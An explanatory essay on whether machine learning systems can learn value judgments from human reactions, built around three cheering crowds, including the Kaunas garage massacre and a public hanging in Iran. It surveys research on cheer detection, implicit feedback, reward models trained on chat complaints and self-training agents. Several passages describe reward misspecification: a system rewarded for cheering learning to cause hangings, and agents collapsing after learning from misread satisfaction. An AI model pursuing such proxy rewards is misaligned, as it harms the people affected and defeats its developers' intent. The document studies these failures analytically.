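# Whether machine learning systems can make value judgments, and how they might learn them from human reactions

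## The problem: three cheering crowds

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine learn human values from evidence about people. *Superintelligence 21*, an online reading guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, presents it as one way to give an AI human values without formally specifying them. The evidence might be what people write, what they choose, how they rate things, or how they react to events. Reactions are an attractive source because they are plentiful and unprompted. Many, such as clapping, booing, thanking and frowning, also seem to be for or against something. Could a machine that observes enough reactions learn which events people consider good or bad? If so, would it be making value judgments, or only predicting the ones people make?

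Consider three crowds that make much the same noise. One is in a football stadium, and the home side has just scored.

Another crowd stood in a square in Pakdasht, a town about 30 kilometres southeast of Tehran, in March 2005. A court had convicted Muhammad Bijeh, aged 24, of killing 17 children and three adults. Officials lashed him a hundred times and hanged him from a crane, and several thousand people cheered, according to The Irish Times' *Iranians cheer as serial killer publicly executed*.

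The last crowd gathered in a garage yard in Kaunas, Lithuania, on 27 June 1941, days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. It watched pro-German Lithuanian nationalists murder more than 50 Jewish men with iron bars, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Aftermath of a massacre at Lietukis Garage in Kovno*.

A German officer, Colonel L. von Bischoffshausen, came across the Kaunas crowd on patrol. In testimony that appears in The Jerusalem Post's *The Lietkis Garage Massacre*, he recalled taking it for a victory celebration or a sporting event "because of the cheering, clapping and laughter". He could also see women standing on chairs and crates to give themselves and their children a better view, but he didn't realize what was happening until he asked. Even then, he was told that the "death dealer of Kovno" (another name for Kaunas) was giving "traitors and collaborators"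 a fitting punishment. Someone in Pakdasht could have described Bijeh's hanging in nearly the same words. In fact, the killers in Kaunas had rounded up their victims at random and picked them for being Jewish, as the journalist Šakienė writes in *Lietūkis Garage Massacre*.

A machine that equated cheering with goodness would label all three events "good". More recordings of cheering wouldn't help, because each would have the same ambiguity.

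### What a cheer detector learns

Engineers can already build the part that recognises the noise. In *Investigating Polyglot Speech Foundation Models for Learning Collective Emotion from Crowds*, Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2025) tested several versions on recordings from events such as matches, concerts and political rallies. A training example is one item from which a machine learns, in this case one second of crowd sound. A label is the answer that people have attached to an example, in this case "approval" (cheering, clapping), "disapproval" (booing, hissing) or "neutral". A classifier is a program that adjusts itself on labelled examples until it can assign labels to new ones. Phukan and colleagues cut 69 clips into 9,515 examples, and their best classifier correctly labelled about 99% of the examples they held back for testing.

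That figure needs some discounting. About 77% of the examples are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would be right about that often. Phukan and colleagues also trained on four fifths of the examples and tested on the rest, and they don't mention keeping all the pieces of one recording in the same set. If pieces of one recording were in both sets, the test was easier than recognising a crowd at an event that wasn't in the training data. Still, telling a cheer from a boo is probably not the hard part.

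In this dataset, "approval" refers to a kind of sound. Each one-second piece has the same label as the clip it came from, and the label doesn't record what the crowd approved of. By the dataset's standard, "approval" would be the correct label for a recording from Pakdasht or Kaunas.

Sound is a poor guide even to the type of event. *An Audio-Visual Dataset and Deep Learning Frameworks for Crowded Scene Classification* (2021), from a project on early detection of protests and riots, reports that a classifier can easily mistake peaceful protests for music events because of the singing and clapping, and that fireworks resemble riots because the bangs sound so much like gunfire. A camera would presumably help with some of those cases, but much less with telling Pakdasht from Kaunas. Both scenes show a killing in front of a crowd, and most of what separates them (twenty murders and a conviction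 in Pakdasht, the choice of victims by ancestry in Kaunas) happened earlier and out of view.

Some systems go a step further and use the cheer as a measure of merit. Merler, Joshi and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Curation of Golf Highlights using Multimodal Excitement Features*, described a program that picks out the best moments of a golf broadcast. They called cheering "perhaps the most veritable form of approval of a player's shot". Their cheer classifier learned from 156 six-second samples of cheering and 193 of other sounds. A stretch of video becomes a candidate only if the classifier finds a cheer in it, and the program then computes

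excitement = 0.61 × cheer + 0.13 × commentator's tone + 0.13 × commentator's words + 0.13 × player's celebration.

If each part runs from 0 to 1, the crowd outweighs the other three combined. Merler and colleagues ran the program on live broadcasts of a major tournament for four days, and it worked. But golf is close to an ideal setting, because the spectators came to see good shots, most of them can recognize one, and the shots they cheer harm nobody.

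Besides sorting video, a score like this could be used to train a machine to seek high scores. The formula would then be the machine's reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number to represent what an agent wants or is trained to seek. A machine rewarded when crowds cheer would learn to bring about whatever makes them cheer, including public hangings.

### Four questions about each crowd

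People easily run together four questions that the same noise seems to answer:

- What did the people present feel?
- What did they judge?
- What do other people judge?
- Was the event in fact good or bad?

In the stadium, the home supporters feel joy and the visiting supporters feel the opposite. If either side calls the goal "good", they mean it was skilful or helped their team. Hardly anyone thinks the goal was morally right or wrong.

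The Pakdasht case is messier. *Iran town rejoices at public hanging*, a news report from the square, describes some of the victims' relatives joining in the chanting and applause and others standing quietly in tears. One spectator wondered whether it was good to have so many children there. Someone who cheered may have felt relief, rage or just the excitement of a crowd, and may or may not have judged that Bijeh deserved to die. The relatives who wept quietly may have judged the execution the same way as those who cheered. People elsewhere judge such events by other standards. In *IHRNGO Condemns Sajad Molayi Hakani's Public Hanging with Children Present* (2025), a response to a later execution, Iran Human Rights called for Iran to abolish the death penalty. By that standard, Bijeh's execution was also wrong, whatever he had done.

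In Kaunas, the noise of the crowd is a poor guide even to how the people who were there reacted. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's (1998) summary of her interview, Vera Silkinaitė, who saw the massacre as a young woman, said that most people turned around as soon as they saw what was happening, while some stayed and encouraged the killers. A microphone in the yard would have picked up the people who stayed but not those who walked away, who may well have been the majority.

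An approval signal is any observable reaction taken as a sign that someone is for or against something, such as a cheer, a frown, thanks or a rating. Its standpoint is the position of the person reacting, who may be a participant, victim, bystander, narrator or member of a later generation. A cheer is very weak evidence of anything if we don't know its standpoint. For the massacre, the people in these positions are the killers, the men they killed, the onlookers, von Bischoffshausen giving his testimony, and the members of the Kaunas Jewish Community who, as Šakienė reports, gathered at the site more than 80 years later to honour the dead.

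A value judgment is a verdict that something is good, bad, right or wrong, not a statement of what happened or what people think. *Philosophy and Value*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a picture. Saying that it has a wooden frame is a description, and saying that the frame looks good is an evaluation. Sacramento State's *Because How to Analyze and Evaluate Ordinary Reasoning*, a teaching page, adds that some sentences look like value judgments but aren't. An important example here is "The crowd thought the killing was justified." It contains a value word but states a fact about a crowd, and someone who abhors the killing can accept it as true.

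Evaluative concepts, such as good, cruel, just and atrocity, are the ones people use to make value judgments. Some of them, like cruel, also describe what they evaluate, and philosophers call these "thick". In *What is value?*, Tappolet and Rossi (2015) doubt that anyone can explain evaluation to someone who has no grasp of it, since assessing a thing's worth is the same as evaluating it. If they are right, a definition alone won't give a machine the concept, which is one reason to try teaching it with examples.

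An endorsed event is one that a stated group of people judges good or justified, and a condemned event is one that the group judges wrong, whatever anyone present did at the time. The description has to name the group. Bijeh's hanging was an endorsed event for many of the people in the square, but it is a condemned event for opponents of the death penalty. The massacre is a condemned event for the people who now commemorate its victims, despite the applause in the yard.

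Philosophers disagree about whether what is in fact good or bad is a separate question at all, which sets it apart from the other questions. Value realists, in Tappolet and Rossi's terms, hold that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Simple subjectivists hold that being good is just having someone's approval. On that view, the massacre was good relative to those who approved of it and bad relative to those who abhor it, and there is nothing further to find out. Many people will find this hard to accept. But even if simple subjectivism is true, a machine would still have to keep the other questions apart, because someone can be excited by a spectacle without approving of it, and one person's approval isn't another's.

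### Predicting and judging

A machine could do three different things with these events. It could predict a reaction, for example, that a crowd will cheer. It could predict a judgment, for example, that most of the people in the square would say Bijeh deserved to die. Or it could make a judgment of its own, for example, that the massacre was wrong.

The clearest way to tell these apart is to ask what would show that the machine was mistaken. A recording settles whether the crowd cheered. Checking a predicted judgment requires asking the people concerned or reading what they wrote, which is less reliable because people hide their opinions and change them. Neither method can test the claim that the massacre was wrong. Even if a survey had found that everyone in Kaunas approved of it in 1941, few people today would withdraw that claim.

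Predicting reactions and predicting judgments are therefore learning problems, which depend on whether the data hold enough information and whether some method can extract it. Making a judgment raises the same questions, plus a philosophical one about what it takes to judge. Tappolet and Rossi note that philosophers usually treat judgments as mental acts, and that many see a close tie between evaluative judgments and motivation. It is far from obvious that a computer program has mental acts or motivation. *Descriptive and Evaluative Meaning* (2005), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that evaluations need not guide action and that "dispassionate evaluation" is no contradiction, since one can assess a thing against criteria. If that is correct, a machine's lack of feeling doesn't disqualify it from making value judgments. But it would still be unclear whose criteria the machine was applying,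 and it might only be calling things "good" in the sense that other people call them good.

The distinction also helps answer a common worry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that treat human behaviour as their ultimate source of information about human preferences. In a forum thread, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a retired reader of Russell's work asked why such a machine wouldn't also learn to lie, steal and cheat. One reply was that a machine can learn that people steal without acquiring any inclination to steal. That seems right, and it applies to the crowds as well. A machine that predicted cheering in the garage yard would be correct, and anyone who took its prediction for a verdict would be making the error. But the reply doesn't answer the reader's main point, which is that accurate knowledge of what people do doesn't by itself provide a standard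 for sorting it into good and bad.

Much of the learning means inferring what caused a reaction. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which starts with how likely a belief seemed before the new evidence, then raises or lowers that likelihood according to how much more often such evidence appears when the belief is true than when it is false. Von Bischoffshausen did something like this without the arithmetic. Cheering crowds are common at games and celebrations and rare at killings, so he guessed a game. That was a sensible inference, but it was wrong. The same rule applies to a cheer at a hanging, where approval of the sentence is only one possible cause.

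The distinction between predicting and judging is hardest to apply to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A base model is a language model that has had only this training and hasn't yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Given the opening lines of a 1941 pamphlet in praise of the killings, a base model would probably continue with more praise, and given the opening of a memorial page it would continue with grief. In both cases it is predicting a judgment from the standpoint set by the text. When an assistant answers "the massacre was wrong", the sentence doesn't specify a standpoint, and a reader can't tell from the words alone whether anything more than prediction produced them.

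Developers now want these systems to do more than follow orders. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its public description of how its models should behave. It wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human values so that they can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the stated aim is for models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complained that many of the document's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The three crowds also differ in how difficult they are to judge. Almost anyone asked today would condemn the massacre, but people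 who know all the facts about Bijeh still disagree about the hanging. A machine could judge the massacre correctly without having learned anything useful about the hanging.

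## What a cheer or a complaint tells a learner

To learn from a reaction, a machine has to detect it, work out what it is about and when its cause occurred, infer the attitude behind it, and decide how much to learn from it. Von Bischoffshausen heard the cheering in Kaunas but was wrong about what it was for. A mistake like that affects every later step, because even a sincere cheer teaches the wrong lesson if the learner attaches it to the wrong event.

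### From a noise to an attitude

Machines do best at detection, but even people make mistakes at it. *The emotional canvas of human screams* reports an experiment in which listeners rated screams for the emotions they conveyed. The ratings tended to fit the situations the screams came from, except that listeners mostly didn't hear happiness in happy screams and mistook them for screams of fear. A machine that learned from these listeners' labels would make the same mistake, which matters because happy screams are common at matches and concerts.

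Finding the target of a reaction is harder. People cheering in a square might be cheering the sentence, the police who caught the man, the end of months of fear, or a speaker on the platform. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) met the same problem in text when it used a language model to classify the sentiment of what 372 Google developers typed to a coding assistant. The model often classified a prompt as negative when it was mostly a pasted error message, although an error message doesn't express anyone's feelings about the assistant. Nam and colleagues fixed this by classifying only the part the developer had written, but there is no way to separate a roar from several thousand people like this.

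Reactions can also come before or after the event they concern. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people watching a simulated taxi and found that their facial reactions tended to fall between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. The early reactions presumably came from people who could see where the taxi was heading. At a public hanging, a cheer might be a response to the prisoner's arrival, the reading of the sentence or the death, and someone could approve of the sentence without enjoying the death.

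Suppose the machine has the right event at the right moment. The attitude behind the reaction may still not be the apparent one:

- A customer who got nothing useful may thank the assistant warmly for trying, out of politeness.
- Sarcasm reverses the words. "Great job" after a blunder is a complaint.
- Onlookers may cheer out of fear, because somebody with a gun is watching them.
- People copy their neighbours, so a cheer may show only that others were cheering.
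- Partisans cheer for a side. A home supporter who applauds a doubtful penalty would boo the same decision at the other end.

*Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, a study of the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, describes applause, cheering and booing as almost automatic and highly contagious. It suggests that they can be evidence of the audience's connection with a candidate and with each other. It gives two conditions for a reliable signal of emotion: observers can recognise the sender's state accurately, and producing the signal takes effort or involves risk. Joining in when a crowd is already cheering involves almost no effort or risk, but refusing to cheer in front of armed men may be very dangerous, so a learner could infer more from silence there than from cheering.

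How much a learner should infer from a reaction depends partly on what it already knows. Ganzetti, McEllin and colleagues (2025), in *Affective observation guides expectations about others' emotional reactions to unfamiliar action outcomes*, designed experiments in which people see someone react to an action and then choose the reaction they expect from a stranger. Some actions were familiar, like peeling potatoes, and some were puzzling, like putting a stick in a balloon. Ganzetti and colleagues predicted that people would expect strangers to share an angry reaction if the action was puzzling, but not if it was familiar. That seems a sensible policy for a machine too, since one angry reaction shouldn't overturn everything it has learned about a familiar action.

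### The hanging crowd in numbers

Bayes' rule makes this kind of weighing explicit. Suppose a machine has a recording of a crowd cheering at a hanging and no information about the place, the victim or who ordered it. The people in the crowd might be cheering because they (A) think the punishment is just, (B) enjoy seeing an outsider harmed, or (C) are afraid not to cheer. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from data.

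| Explanation | Prior probability | Chance of a cheer | After one cheer | Chance of a later prosecution | After a cheer and a prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: punishment just | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| B: enjoy harm | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| C: afraid | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

To get the probability of A after one cheer, multiply its prior by the chance of a cheer under A, then divide by the total for all three explanations:

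P(A | cheer) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.72 ≈ 0.42.

Approving, cruel and frightened people all cheer at hangings fairly often, so hearing a cheer changes the probabilities only a little. It makes A slightly less likely, because on these numbers people who think the punishment is just are the least likely to cheer.

Suppose the machine then learns that the authorities later prosecuted the organisers. The example sets the chance of prosecution at 0.1 if the crowd thought the punishment just and 0.6 otherwise, on the assumption that crowds more often think a punishment just when it is lawful. Multiplying again gives 0.03, 0.144 and 0.108, and dividing each by their total gives the last column. This fact from outside the square changes the probabilities far more than the cheer did, but it doesn't help distinguish cruelty from fear because it is equally likely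 under both. To distinguish them, the machine would need other evidence, such as whether guards were watching the crowd.

The prosecution is only informative if the courts are independent of the organisers. In Pakdasht, officials carried out a court's sentence, so a prosecution was very unlikely whatever the crowd's motives. A machine that used the numbers in the table anyway would treat the absence of a prosecution as evidence and raise A from 0.42 to 0.62, which would be a mistake. (What punishment itself reveals is a separate problem.)

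A worse error is to count cheers as if they were independent. If twenty people cheer, the machine multiplies the prior of A by 0.6 twenty times, and does the same for B with 0.8 and C with 0.9. A falls to about 0.07%, B to 12%, and C rises to 87%. If approving people cheer only 60% of the time, all twenty would cheer in about one in 27,000 such groups, while all twenty would cheer in about one in eight groups of frightened people. The shift toward C is reasonable, since unanimous applause can be a sign of fear, but its calculated size depends on the assumption that everyone decided alone.

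Mann, Faria and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of audience applause*, tested mathematical models of how clapping spreads after an academic talk. A person's probability of starting to clap rose in proportion to the number of people already clapping, regardless of how near they were. If one person at the hanging started and nineteen copied, the twenty cheers hold no more information than one, so A should stay at 0.42. If three people started independently, A should be about 0.27. A machine that ignores the copying will grow overconfident as more microphones are added.

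The calculation also assigns the whole crowd a single motive, when a real crowd probably contains all three. And the list of explanations may leave out the right one. The chances that an onlooker stays silent are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 under the three explanations, so one silence raises the probability of A to 0.71. None of the explanations covers someone who is horrified and free to say nothing, so the machine would count that person as a probable supporter of the hanging. In Kaunas, where most people reportedly turned away, this would be a very bad error. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct it, because observed behaviour doesn't by itself supply the list of possible motives or their priors.

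### Learning what faces mean

The chances of a cheer in that example are invented, but a machine could estimate such numbers from recordings of how people react to events whose value to them is already known. EMPATHIC, the system for which Cui and colleagues filmed their taxi watchers, is based on this idea.

The researchers recruited 17 people, mostly computer science students, and paid them according to how well the taxi did on a small grid map. The taxi earned 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. To give participants something to react to, the researchers made it drive erratically, heading for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random. Participants knew that a camera was recording their reactions for research, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi anything.

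Because the payments gave the viewers a reason to want the taxi to succeed, Cui and colleagues could label each reaction with the reward at that moment. A neural network then learned to predict the probability of each of the three rewards from facial movements and head motion. The team deliberately left the map out of the network's input, because a network that relies only on reactions can in principle be used for a different task.

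To infer what a viewer wants, the program considers the six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three kinds of object. It starts with equal probabilities and updates them as the taxi runs into things:

P(assignment | event, reaction) ∝ P(event | reaction, assignment) × P(assignment).

This is the same sort of calculation as for the hanging, except that the network supplies the probabilities.

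The six researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the reactions with the objects disguised, then ranked the objects by reward. Their mean score was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average for guessing. Only one, who scored 0.57, was clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on episodes that the researchers had held back from training. In a live test with ten new viewers, a taxi that learned from their faces earned more than a random driver in nine cases. In seven of the ten, the program ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that would lead to the best driving. The network also transferred to a robot arm sorting cans for recycling. Averaged over viewers, its ranking of eight arm movements scored 0.70 against the true ranking.

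Smiles made up a large share of the expressions but didn't correlate strongly with either good or bad events, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as approval. Frowns and nods were more informative. Single expressions also revealed little about how bad an event was, such as whether a loss was small or large.

These results are modest, and they come from a small group of people who had nothing else in the room to react to. Later studies have used other signals. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), robots learned from EEG recordings of people's brain activity. In the middle and late phases of training, they succeeded about as often as robots that received frequent programmed rewards. The decoding of the signals often needed to be only somewhat better than chance.

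The payment is the more important limitation for the three crowds. Cui and colleagues knew what their viewers wanted because the payment gave the viewers a reason to want it. Nobody can label the faces in Pakdasht that way, because people disagree about whether the hanging was good.

### What users write back

Chat assistants have made reactions far more plentiful. A user who replies "I said size 9" is giving feedback on the previous answer, and nobody had to pay for it. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used such messages to train a reward model, a program that scores answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones. Developers usually train reward models on people's choices between pairs of answers, but *WILDREWARD* used ordinary conversations from a public collection called WildChat.

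Most follow-up messages don't show whether the user liked the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000, 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues therefore had a language model sort messages into five levels (explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction), with neutral as the default unless there was strong evidence otherwise. They then reclassified about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because they resembled messages with positive feedback, and the new label appeared correct in 18 of the 20 cases they checked. Discarding the remaining neutral messages left about 186,000 examples at four levels.

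WildReward, the resulting model, estimates the probability that an answer belongs above each level:

score = 1 + P(above level 1) + P(above level 2) + P(above level 3).

The score is the level of satisfaction the model predicts, from 1 to 4. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer despite misleading style, the larger version of WildReward was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model tested. On another test, RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, lower than all but one of its rivals. When Peng and colleagues used its scores to train a Llama model, the average result on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6.

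Users often complain when an assistant refuses a sensitive request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these unjustified complaints, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final number of examples. Without the correction, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a correct refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, against 90.4% with it. The uncorrected model had learned to give refusals low scores in general, which also made it better at favouring helpful answers to harmless requests (97% against 72%).

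A reward model that took users' complaints at face value learned something false about what assistants should do. The users really were annoyed, so reading their complaints more accurately wouldn't have fixed this. Peng and colleagues needed a standard for when annoyance is justified, and they got it from the language model that did the checking.

Nam and colleagues found the same shortage of positive feedback among Google's developers. About 7% of turns contained negative sentiment and 1% positive, while developers clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only 0.6%. The automatic sentiment labels agreed with human ones in 75% of the cases the researchers checked. Nam and colleagues point out that sentiment reflects how developers perceive an answer, so they may be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

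Some reactions contain no words. An AI Overview is a generated summary that a search engine shows above its ordinary results. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict users' ratings of these summaries from what they did on the page. In traditional search research, spending more than 30 seconds on a clicked page counts as a good sign. After an AI Overview, a visit that long might mean that the summary failed and the user had to look elsewhere, or that it made the user curious to read more.

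Wang and colleagues' system, STaRS, has a language model interpret each action in context before it predicts a rating from 1 to 5. They tested it on 554 searches by 31 people in a laboratory study and on 1,318 searches from a commercial search engine's logs. The predictions correlated with users' own ratings at about 0.41 in the laboratory study and 0.46 in the commercial data. That was better than every other method they tried, but even the higher correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. In the commercial data, STaRS recovered at least one of the user's stated reasons for a rating in only half the cases.

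The pattern of a conversation can also help a learner tell how much a user liked it. Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, predicted which of two conversations a user had rated higher. A language model that used the full text was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used only timing and measures of how the topic changed was right 68% of the time, and combining the two approaches raised this to 80%. A learner studying a crowd might likewise learn more from what people did before and after the cheer than from a cleaner recording of it.

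### Asking whether a reaction is a verdict

Politeness and sarcasm cause the most trouble when a machine keeps learning without supervision. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied a small language model that worked in a simulated online shop by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge was sometimes the true outcome, sometimes the model itself, and sometimes a separate program that interpreted the customer's reaction using the customer's request but not the result.

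An early version of the program learned mostly from WildReward's labelled messages. It rated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90% confidence. Kongsilp then had a much larger language model label a wider range of reactions, including invented ones that were sarcastic or politely unhappy, and trained a replacement on them. The replacement still rated only how satisfied the customer was. In three of five two-week runs, it counted between one and three polite farewells as successes on the first night. The shopping model then trained on those failures, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered.

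The final version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, hedging, settling for less, silence and moving on without comment don't count. If the reaction is a clear verdict, the program then checks how good the verdict is. A reaction has to pass a confidence threshold on both checks before the shopping model learns from it.

Even the larger language model often mislabelled the difficult reactions. Under the instructions for the two-question version, it labelled half of the sarcastic reactions and half of the politely unhappy ones as approval, although it had written them itself. It did the same with a quarter of the reactions from people who were settling for less and 16% of the thanks for trying.

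Kongsilp compared the two-question program with its predecessor on 2,622 reactions from earlier runs. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% against 70%. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Kongsilp designed the simulated customers and put a near copy of one of their farewells in the labelling instructions. The customers weren't scripted to be sarcastic, so the comparison doesn't show how well the program handles sarcasm.

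With the two-question judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 the model reached when it learned from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after a single misread farewell. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were failures. Clear approval was rare, so they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about twenty for the model that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

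Better interpretation of people's reactions can't correct for what those people are unable to see. In a different experiment, Kongsilp moved the system to a customer-service test in which the customer can't see whether the agent has completed the task. One simulated customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights, the agent failed to do it, and the customer thanked it and left. The program classified this as full approval, which correctly described the customer's attitude. Overall, 80% of the conversations it accepted as lessons were failures, and the larger of the two models tested went from solving 25% of airline tasks to 2%.

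Some of the people in Kaunas may have been in a similar position. Anyone who believed the victims were "traitors and collaborators" could have sincerely approved of what they mistook for a punishment. A machine that correctly inferred their approval would still be wrong to treat it as approval of what actually happened in the yard.

Giving reactions a smaller role can limit such errors. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses a user's next message as noisy evidence about the preceding part of a conversation, and combines it with a check on whether the agent completed the task. The method therefore works only for tasks whose completion can be checked. It improved average results, mostly in telecom tasks with plenty of feedback, but worsened them in some other domains.

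All of these chat and search systems learn, at best, whether a user is satisfied with an answer, which is much narrower than whether an event was good. The user asked for the answer and can often tell whether it meets the request. A hanging has no request to compare it with, and the person it affects most can't give feedback afterwards. Even in a chat, a user can be satisfied with an answer that harms someone else. Someone who asks for a threatening letter and gets an effective one may sincerely thank the assistant. A perfect satisfaction detector would count that as a success, because the letter's recipient isn't in the conversation.

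## What punishment reveals about the act and the punisher

Punishment is a harm that people often endorse, and it tends to resemble the harm being punished. A kidnapper and a prison officer both lock someone in a room. The officials in Pakdasht killed a man because he had killed. A machine that has learned to label every harm as bad will label a fair prison sentence as wrong. But if it treats every punisher's judgment as correct, it will label dissidents as wicked, because some governments imprison them.

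A sanction rewards or penalises someone for an act, and a punishment is a sanction that penalises. A punishment is evidence about both how bad the act was and what the punisher wants. In Kaunas, someone told von Bischoffshausen that the men being killed in the yard were traitors getting what they deserved. If he had thought the killers were fair, the killings would have given him a reason to think badly of the victims. Once he knew that the killers had picked the men for being Jewish, he would have learned a great deal about the killers from the same killings, but nothing about whether the men had committed a crime.

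### Working backwards from a punishment

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, built a mathematical model of how observers draw conclusions about the act and the punisher together. It uses inverse planning, working back from what someone did to the beliefs and motives that best explain it. The observer imagines how different kinds of authority would respond to acts of different wrongness, then works out which combination would most probably have led to the response the authority chose.

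The imagined authority weighs three things: the effect on the target, the proportion between punishment and wrong, and its own gain or loss. In slightly simplified notation, the utility of a response p (how attractive the authority finds it) is

U(p) = b × T(p) + k₀ × j × J(p) + k₁ × s × S(p).

- T(p) is the effect on the target. It is 0 if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments.
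- J(p) is how well the response fits the wrong.
- S(p) is the direct benefit to the authority, negative if punishing is costly.
- b is the authority's bias, from −0.5 to 0.5. A negative b means that the authority wants the target to suffer.
- j and s, each from 0 to 1, are how much the authority cares about justice and about itself.
- k₀ and k₁ are constants that put the terms on a common scale.

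The justice term depends on harshness, h(p), which rises with the target's suffering and falls with the wrongness of the act, w:

h(p) = h₀ − a × T(p) − c × w.

Here a and c are positive constants that set how much suffering balances a given amount of wrong, and the constant h₀ shifts the whole scale. If h(p) is zero or below, the response is fair or too lenient, and J(p) = h(p). If h(p) is above zero, the response is too harsh, and J(p) = −γ × h(p), where γ sets how much worse excess is than leniency. J is therefore highest when the punishment fits.

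Real authorities don't always choose the option with the highest utility, so the model uses a "softmax" rule, which makes better options more probable without making them certain:

P(p | w, b, j, s) = exp(β × U(p)) / Σ exp(β × U(q)).

The sum runs over every response q that the authority could have chosen. If β is 0 the authority picks at random, and if β is large it nearly always picks the best option. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to all four unknowns:

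P(w, b, j, s | p) ∝ P(p | w, b, j, s) × P(w, b, j, s).

The last factor is what the observer believed beforehand, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

A small case with made-up numbers shows how much depends on that last factor. Suppose an act is either harmless (w = 0) or seriously wrong (w = 1), and an authority can do nothing, punish mildly or punish harshly (T = 0, −0.5 or −1). Leave out self-interest, set β to 3, h₀ to 0 and the other constants to 1. A fair authority (j = 1, b = 0) then punishes harshly 79% of the time if the act is seriously wrong and 4% of the time if it is harmless. A hostile authority (j = 0, b = −0.5) does so 59% of the time either way. Four observers see one harsh punishment:

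| Observer beforehand | Act is wrong: before | After | Authority is fair: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the authority, unsure about the act | 50% | 89% | 90% | 86% |
| Distrusts the authority, unsure about the act | 50% | 53% | 10% | 7% |
| Thinks the act wrong, unsure about the authority | 90% | 95% | 50% | 55% |
| Thinks the act harmless, unsure about the authority | 10% | 20% | 50% | 16% |

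The 89% comes from adding the two cases in which the act is wrong, 0.45 × 0.79 for a fair authority and 0.05 × 0.59 for a hostile one, and dividing the sum, about 0.38, by the total for all four combinations, 0.43. The observer who trusts the authority learns about the act, while the one who thinks the act harmless learns mostly about the authority. The distrustful observer learns almost nothing about the act, which seems right when the punisher is a known persecutor.

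The model leaves out an important kind of authority, one who is sincerely mistaken about how wrong an act is. Its authorities can be selfish, biased or indifferent to justice, but they all know how wrong the act was, because w enters their choice directly. A judge who sincerely sentences someone for witchcraft doesn't fit. Under the model, an observer who correctly believes that this judge is fair will infer that the defendant did something terrible. A designer could add a separate variable for what the authority believes about the act, but the punishment would then mainly reveal that belief, and the learner would need other evidence about whether the authority's moral beliefs are any good.

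The model also has only one standard of proportion, because Radkani and colleagues assumed a general concept of justice, with the same constants for every story and observer. Under that assumption, two people who agree about Bijeh's crimes and the court's motives would have nothing left to disagree about, yet one may support the hanging while the other thinks no crime justifies an execution.

### What people concluded

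To test the model, Radkani and colleagues needed acts that nobody had an opinion about, so they invented societies. In one story, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". In the first study, 358 participants each read six stories. Some stories described the authority as caring or not particularly caring about justice, some described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong, and some did neither. Participants rated the act and the authority's motives before learning how the authority responded, and again for each of the three possible responses.

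When the authority was just and the act unfamiliar, participants judged the act 1.28 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. Harsh punishment raised the rating by 0.61 points compared with mild punishment. When the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the effect of punishing fell by 0.59 points, to about 0.70. Participants therefore discounted this authority's punishments by a little under half, but still learned something from them. The distrustful observer in the made-up case above discounts punishment much more heavily.

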